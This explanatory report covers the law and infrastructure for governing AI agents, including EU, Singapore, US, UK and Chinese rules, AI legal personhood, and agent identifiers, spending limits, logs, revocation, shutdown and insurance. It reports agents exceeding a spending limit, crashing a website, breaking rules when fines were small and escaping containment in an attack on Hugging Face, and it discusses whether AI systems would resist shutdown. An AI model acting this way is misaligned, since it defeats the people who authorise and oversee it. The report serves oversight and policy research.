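The EU's AI Act is among the most detailed binding laws on AI, but it is mainly designed to prevent harm rather than compensate people for it. Individuals can't sue for a breach of the Act itself, though they can complain to a national authority or sue under other EU laws.

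The Act divides duties among three roles. In the paper's example, the AI developer is the model provider, the software company is the system provider, and the employer is the deployer, meaning whoever uses a system under their own authority. Most agents count as AI systems, but most of the system provider's duties apply only if the system is "high-risk".

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment or justice. An agent that only buys paper meets neither condition. If the employer had the same agent sort job applications, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the employer would take on the duties of its provider. The software company would then have to help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the agent for high-risk use.

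General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not have a particular use in mind. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission proposed treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This would make the rules harder to avoid, but it could also bring in many agents that nobody ever uses for high-risk purposes.

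Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Lawmakers had not yet finished the Act, so the share could be lower today. Classification still matters a great deal because providers usually assess their own systems and don't need a regulator's approval before selling them.

#### What high-risk status requires

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout a system's life and make it accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that recognises images but much harder for an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance, since the agent has to balance efficiency against fairness and no single decision is clearly correct. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but in practice it mostly concerns technical faults, backups and fail-safes, and an agent with no technical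 faults could still pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted.

The rules on human oversight have a more basic gap. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and suspend it if certain risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that nothing clearly obliges the deployer to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. A software company could therefore supply a screen for approving large orders, and the employer could never turn it on.

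This gap may be smaller than it looks. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and a court could read that duty to include any oversight measures the instructions describe. Even then, human review and stop buttons would still have the limits described earlier.

#### What model providers must do

The Act's most useful duties for governing agents fall on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies have to test their models and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the models' advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply and lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The testing has to include what a model can do with tools and a scaffold, so it directly covers agents.

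When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. The code lets providers choose measures they consider "appropriate" and doesn't prescribe an emergency stop for agents. The model developer has the most demanding duties, though it knows least about what the paper agent does each day. The employer is best placed to watch the agent but has hardly any duties under the Act.

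Companies that make the tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act leaves much of their role to contracts. If a faulty search tool had caused the paper agent to crash the stationer's website, the tool's maker might have no direct duties under the Act.

#### Dates and enforcement

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight sensitive areas and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. An employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties yet, although discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

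National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on their own models. In late 2025, the Office had about 125 staff for all its work, which covers much more than agents. METR, which works almost entirely on the risks of advanced agents, had about 30.

Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to hire more technical staff. Its senior technical staff earn $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. The extra year or more before the high-risk rules begin gives regulators time to recruit, although public pay scales usually change more slowly than agents are changing now.

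### Singapore, the United States, the UK and China

Singapore has written the most detailed government guidance for agents. It launched its framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the world's first of its kind. After more than 60 companies commented, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 in May and updated it on 5 June.

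IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It distinguishes what an agent is able to do from how freely it can decide, then sets out four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes actions and a person approves each one.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps.
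- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.
- The agent works alone and a person may check the results afterwards.

The third level would suit the paper agent. If any commitment above $200 had needed the manager's approval, the agent could still have bought paper every month but couldn't have signed the $6,600 contract alone. The framework acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent when many are deployed, and it recommends checking whether human approval still works. One way is to track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests.

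The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its practical value will depend on whether courts, insurers and customers start treating it as the standard a careful company should meet. If they do, courts could decide negligence cases by whether a company followed it.

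In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote technical standards and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST can't force companies to follow its standards, but government contracts and later laws may refer to them.

Most binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this approach avoids the EU's difficulty in classifying systems by their intended use, but leaves out capable agents from smaller companies. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so neither would help the stationer much. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy is less ambitious but much more relevant to ordinary losses.

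The UK has no general AI law and instead applies existing rules on contracts, negligence, consumer protection and personal data. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the data protection regulators of the UK, France and Spain have published their views on agents. These publications show how regulators may apply existing data protection rules, but they don't create new law. Those rules apply to an agent that reads a customer's emails, regardless of how it makes payments.

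China also regulates agents partly through laws written for other systems. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make companies that offer such services to the public responsible for the content their systems produce. The E-Commerce Law covers whether an agent's contract is valid. The Hangzhou ruling suggests that Chinese courts may require proof of fault before they make a provider pay for a chatbot's mistakes.

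| Place | Main rules relevant to agents | Binding? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Yes | Model duties apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU | Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | No | Version 1.5, updated in June 2026 |
| US, federal | NIST's agent standards work | No | Began in February 2026 |
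| California | Transparency act; ban on the "autonomous AI" defence | Yes | Both in force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK | Existing private, consumer and data protection law | Yes | No general AI law |
| China | E-Commerce Law; 2023 generative AI measures | Yes | Both in force |

A company that uses the same agent in several countries can't rely on one set of rules. But limiting the agent's spending, recording its actions and having a person check those actions would help the company almost everywhere, either to meet a legal duty or to show that it had been careful.

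### Should an agent be a legal person?

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, although they have no minds or bodies. Some scholars think advanced AI systems should have at least part of this status.

Salib and Goldstein make the best-known case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AI systems that are powerful, plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. If people can switch such a system off or take whatever it has, it has little to lose by attacking first. Because people know this, they have more reason to strike before it does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

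One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of seizing $100 million and gets nothing if it fails. An attack is then worth $50 million on average. If the system could earn $5 million a year by trading, peace would be worth more after ten years. But it has to be able to enforce its contracts, or people could take its work and refuse to pay. It also needs property rights, or they could pay and then take the money back.

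This argument is about human safety and doesn't require AI systems to be conscious. Its weakest point is the value of trade, because a system that could do everything people do at very little cost might gain almost nothing from trading with them. The argument also depends on the system caring about future income and believing that courts will protect it. It gives little reason to grant rights to the paper agent, which has no plan to attack anyone.

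The usual objection to giving an agent legal status is that owners would use it to protect themselves. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people could exploit artificial legal persons to avoid responsibility. If the paper agent were a separate legal person with $1,000, the supplier and the stationer might have claims totaling $10,600 against it. They would get about nine cents per dollar, and the employer could keep its own money.

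Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital, or by keeping the owner liable as well. Part of the danger already exists, because the employer can set up a small company, put $1,000 in it and have the agent trade in the company's name. Courts sometimes make owners pay when they abuse a company in this way, but victims can't count on it.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that some American company laws may already let software run a company that has no human members. Other scholars dispute this reading, and many states dissolve a company that stays without members for too long. Even so, an agent without legal personhood may be able to act through a company that has it.

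Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs*, discussed earlier, proposes using this deliberately. Their "algorithmic corporation" would be owned by people but run by AI systems, and could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Victims would have a named defendant with assets. That would help the stationer only if the corporation had enough money to pay, so the proposal still needs a solution to the problem of the $1,000 company.

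Idaho passed a law ruling out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies. The enacted laws keep responsibility with people and companies, which makes sense while agents have no reliable way to pay for harm. But they don't specify which person or company someone harmed by an agent can sue, or stop anyone from operating an agent through a company with little money.

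Another proposal would give agents legal duties without giving them rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse to take illegal actions, even when their principals order them to. Otherwise, someone could use agents as "henchmen" to commit crimes that most employees would refuse to. This design doesn't depend on an agent fearing punishment, and it would work even when nobody can find the operator.

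It would be harder in practice, because laws conflict between countries and even lawyers often disagree about what counts as reasonable. Some models in the toner experiment described earlier broke a rule when the fine was small, so developers would have to train agents to obey the law whatever the penalty. Such training could prevent fraud or hacking, but ordering too much paper is legal, so a law-abiding agent could still leave the employer with 80 spare reams a month.

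## How could agents be identified, limited and stopped?

Companies already have tools that could identify, limit and stop an agent that a business rents from a software firm. These tools are much less effective against an agent that someone runs at home on an open-weight model, because fewer companies can use them on it.

The paper-buying agent from the previous section shows where each tool would apply. In January, the office manager told it to spend no more than $200 a month. In June, it signed a $6,600 contract for paper and crashed a stationer's website.

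### Setting up the agent

The software company first gives the agent an identifier, a checkable credential that links it to its operator and permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an identifier with two parts. The first is a string unique to this instance of the agent, the one that works for this office and has its own history. The second is a set of attributes, such as the operator's name, past incidents and the agent that started it, which lets someone trace a complaint about a sub-agent to its parent. A digital signature makes the identifier hard to forge.

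An agent's identifier needn't show its manager's name to everyone. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the link between an agent and a person to a car's number plate, and suggest that only authorised bodies might be able to look up the person.

Registration puts these links in a central record. Registering every instance would be hard, since 500 agents that each start ten sub-agents a day would add 5,000 entries a day. A more practical system would register operators and let them issue identifiers to their own agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain system in which a registrar ties every agent to a human owner, so that penalties reach a person.

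Next, the employer signs a statement of what the agent may do in its name. The payment mandates described earlier are one form of this. If the statement had allowed paper orders of up to $200 a month and no commitment longer than a month, the supplier's software could have rejected the contract automatically. The supplier would have had a good reason to check, because a supplier that knows about a limit can't claim that the agent seemed to have more authority. But the statement would reveal the office's budget, which a seller could use to charge more. A better design would let the supplier ask only whether a particular order is within the limit.

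Permissions restrict what the agent's own software can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats how much autonomy an agent is allowed as a separate decision from how much it is capable of. A model that could negotiate year-long contracts might be given only a stock spreadsheet, a supplier search and a form for single orders. A cap of 60 requests an hour to any one website would have protected the stationer.

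A spending limit has to cover what an agent commits to as well as what it pays. Suppose an agent signs a $6,600 contract payable in instalments of $550, and its employer's bank refuses payments above $200 a month. The bank will block the first instalment, but the employer will still owe the $6,600. The limit should also apply to the agent and its sub-agents combined. Otherwise, ten sub-agents with a $200 limit each could spend $2,000 a month.

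### When something goes wrong

While the agent works, its operator can watch it in real time and keep logs for later. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that some harms appear only after a long delay, so logs may have to outlast the agent. Keeping them that long conflicts with the privacy many business customers want. At the time, Google's "no-logging" option for its language models kept records for 72 hours. If the stationer's site had crashed on a Friday evening and the owner had complained on Tuesday, those records would already have been deleted.

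The stationer can see the requests that brought down the site, but not whose agent sent them. The model's developer has a record of the agent's prompts under a customer account, but doesn't know that a website crashed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

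Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it while the agent is still active. An authorised investigator puts an unusual phrase, such as an invented product name, on a page the agent will read. The phrase enters the agent's prompt, and the company hosting the model searches its logs from a narrow period for that phrase. This worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator wasn't trying to hide. It can't work if the operator runs the model on their own hardware.

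Once the operator knows about the problem, the issuer can revoke the agent's credentials. Revocation works only if other services check for it. If suppliers download a list of cancelled identifiers once a day, the agent can keep ordering for up to 24 hours. Credentials that last an hour and renew automatically would cut the delay to at most an hour, but an outage at the issuer would then stop everyone's agents.

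A bank can also cancel the agent's card token. Cutting off an agent's access to cryptocurrency is harder, because whoever has the private key controls the money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary permission that someone can withdraw.

Finally, the software company turns off the agent's timer and its sub-agents, or the hosting company closes the account they run on. A shared identifier helps with this step too. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which several websites report the same malfunctioning agent to the company running it, which can then shut it down everywhere. Without the identifier, each website could block the agent only from its own pages.

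Shutting down an agent doesn't cancel the contracts it has already made. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest "rollbacks", agreed ways to undo an agent's actions. Sellers may resist rollbacks because frequent cancellations make demand hard to predict, and owners may supervise their agents less if mistakes are easy to reverse.

### What each measure requires

| Measure | Who must cooperate | Main cost to privacy or competition | Agents it misses |
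|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Operators, and the services that check it | Services could track one user across many sites | Those without one |
| Registration | Operators and a registry | A central record that thieves or governments could misuse | Unregistered ones |
| Signed authority | Principals and the firms they deal with | May reveal a buyer's budget | Those dealing with firms that don't check |
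| Narrow permissions | Operators and toolmakers | Large toolmakers could favour their own agents | Those whose operators set no limits |
| Spending limits | Banks, card networks and wallet providers | Payment firms learn more about customers | Those that spend nothing or control their own money |
| Activity logs | Operators, model developers and toolmakers | Exposes personal and business data | Those run entirely on private computers |
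| Incident reports | Victims, investigators and model developers | Investigators may search innocent customers' records | Those that leave no traceable account |
| Revocation | Issuers, and every service that relies on them | A mistake can lock a user out of many services | Those using services that don't check |
| Shutdown by the host | Hosting companies | Gives a few large hosts power over their customers | Those on their owners' hardware |

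Logging agents' activity intrudes more on people's privacy as they delegate more. If an agent books someone's travel, answers their email and does their shopping, a full log of the agent's activity is nearly a full log of the person's. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators access to identifiable records only when they can show a strong need.

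The main danger to competition is that banks and websites may accept only agents from a few approved companies. People who run their own agents would then have to switch to those companies' agents or do without. A free, automatic way to get an identifier would help. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, created such a system for the certificates that secure websites.

### Where could someone enforce a rule?

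A rule about agents could apply to model developers, cloud hosts, payment firms, websites or operators. The table covers cases where only one of them takes part, and compares the rented paper agent with an identical one that a hobbyist runs on a home computer, using an open-weight model.

| The only participant | Rented agent | Hobbyist's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can trace the account and cut off the model | Can do nothing, because the hobbyist has already downloaded the model |
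| Cloud host | Can close the account and stop the agent | Has no role |
| Payment firm | Can block purchases, but not website traffic or emails | The same for cards, and less for cryptocurrency |
| Website | Can protect its own pages | The same |
| Operator | Can limit or stop everything | The same, if the hobbyist is willing |

*Model developers* could cut off most of the well-known agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, which come from three companies. But a developer that sees only prompts may not know that anything has gone wrong, so it needs reports from others.

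Cloud hosts are best at noticing large numbers of agents, because thousands of them use a lot of computing power, but a single agent looks like any other small customer. Payment firms can prevent expensive mistakes, but they could not have stopped the MJ Rathbun agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, because it involved no purchase.

Websites can block the widest range of agents because they can turn one away whatever model or computer it uses. But each site protects only itself. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 could still send false invoices through Stripe after email providers had blocked it.

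The operator has the most control over an agent and is usually the best place to start. But this helps little when the operator is careless, hostile or unknown, which is when other people most need protection.

The rented agent depends on all five, and most of them have a contract with someone that they can end. The hobbyist's agent may deal only with websites and payment firms. A rule for model developers or hosts would therefore raise the software company's costs without affecting the hobbyist. Such a rule is still worthwhile if most harm comes from ordinary businesses making mistakes, but it won't do much to stop someone who intends harm.

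Requiring an identifier when an agent uses a service treats agents more equally, because the rule applies wherever they run. A bank could require one for a $10,000 transfer, for example. In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues recommend concentrating on services with large effects, such as big financial transfers and tools for contacting people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. Another option is to reduce the legal liability of people who run their own agents if they follow the standards, which would give hobbyists a reason to do so voluntarily.

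### What is already in use?

At the end of 2025, websites could not easily identify most prominent agents. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven published the stable technical details a website needs to recognise them. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, using an existing web standard, HTTP Message Signatures. Six looked like ordinary people using Chrome, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

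The first shop to insist on stable identification would have turned away 23 of the 30 products and any customers using them. Developers had little reason to add identifiers that few shops checked. Visa's protocol for shopping agents, which also uses signed requests, may help because it offers both sides a completed sale.

Off switches were more common, with 20 of the 30 agents having a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none despite running autonomously, and some business platforms could only stop all of a customer's agents at once. A company with 500 agents would hesitate to shut them all down over a minor fault in one.

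Standards work continued in 2026. NIST's programme covers agent identity, and PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols that let agents communicate. Common protocols would make identifiers easier to add, but agents can exchange messages without identifying their operators.

There is much better evidence that these measures can work technically than that they reduce harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature. On the web, certificates that confirm a website's identity became normal after browsers began warning people about sites without them. Privacy seals were less successful. According to the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, TRUSTe, a company that certified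 websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. These examples are a good reason to start with facts that are easy to verify, such as who operates an agent, before certifying that an agent is safe.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date on an agent's permissions stops the agent even if its owner has forgotten it. Suppose owners forget 1,000 agents a month, and each would run for two years without an expiry date. About 24,000 forgotten agents would be running at any time. If permissions lasted 90 days, a forgotten agent would run for another 45 days on average, and the number would fall to about 1,500.

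But renewal takes time. If a company has 500 agents and spends five minutes on each renewal, 90-day permissions would take about 167 hours a year. Weekly permissions would take about 2,170 hours, which is more than a full-time job, and the person doing it would probably start renewing everything without looking. With 90-day permissions, the office manager would have had to review the paper agent in April, two months before it signed the contract.

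Permissions can also expire when the agent changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which an independent body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer has to renew the certificate if the agent's model, prompts, tools or surroundings change. This works well for distinct changes, such as a new tool, but less well for gradual ones, such as small daily changes to an agent's notes, so a long-running agent's certificate also needs a fixed expiry date.

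An expiry date has no effect unless something enforces it. The software company can program the rented agent to stop on that date. The agent on the hobbyist's computer would keep running after its identifier expired, though a bank that checks identifiers would refuse to deal with it.

### Insurance and deposits

Lawmakers could require operators to insure their agents or leave a deposit, so that victims get paid even if the operator has little money. In the earlier example, the software company's 500 agents cause an average of five website crashes a year at $4,000 each, or $20,000 of damage.

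A separate $4,000 deposit for each of the 500 agents would tie up $2 million. At 5% interest, that costs $100,000 a year, five times the expected damage. A shared deposit of $50,000 would be far cheaper and could pay for 12 crashes. If crashes were independent, more than 12 would happen in only about one year in 500. But the agents run the same software, so one bad update could make all of them crash a website. The victims would then lose $2 million, and the deposit would cover 2.5 cents of each dollar lost. An insurer that covers many software companies can absorb such a loss more easily, unless those companies all use the same faulty model.

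Deposits are hardest on small operators. The hobbyist would have to set aside $4,000 for an agent that buys perhaps a few hundred dollars of paper a year, while a large company could easily afford a shared fund. Insurance costs less up front, but the insurer has to know how risky an agent is. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes basing premiums on how independently an agent operates, how persistent its goals are and how rigid its preferences are. An insurer could also look at how often people reject an agent's proposed actions, which is more like the accident records that car insurers use.

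Ruan and Zhang combine deposits with automatic freezes, which stop suspicious activity before a person reviews it. The freezes suit fast-moving agents, but a false alarm would also freeze honest businesses. Mandatory insurance, like an identifier, affects hobbyists only if the services they use require proof of it.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers would prevent the hardest cases by not building fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) object to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, but not to agents in general. An agent could run for years with a budget and still be what they call semi-autonomous, as long as people decided which functions it could use.

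Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. Developers of less autonomous agents control what code the agents can run and can, for example, block them from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code could create security breaches that no developer foresaw. The researchers found no clear benefit to offset this risk.

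They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The example strongly supports human control over irreversible decisions. It is less relevant to buying paper, where a mistake costs some money and a person could check the order afterwards.

Some reply that full autonomy could bring large benefits. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and some expect it to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of full autonomy will outweigh the benefits in most cases, but says it may be justified if human involvement would make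 the result worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its actions can't affect anyone outside.

The newsletter essay *on the loose* argues that some of the abilities an agent would need to sustain itself also make it useful to businesses. A company wants an agent that can fix a broken tool and finish the job overnight. Banning those abilities would make agents less useful, and the ban would be hard to maintain. A ban on using them outside set limits, which is closer to what Mitchell and colleagues propose, would still allow most of that work.

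The definition would also need to be more precise to become a rule. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Staufer and colleagues place some products from 2025 at the highest of five levels of autonomy, where the user only observes. Coding agents write and run new code every day, usually within limits, and whether the proposal covers them depends on how firm those limits are.

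The attack on Hugging Face, where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote the paper, supports the paper's call for better ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. But a ban on deliberately building fully autonomous agents would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had meant to keep the models contained.
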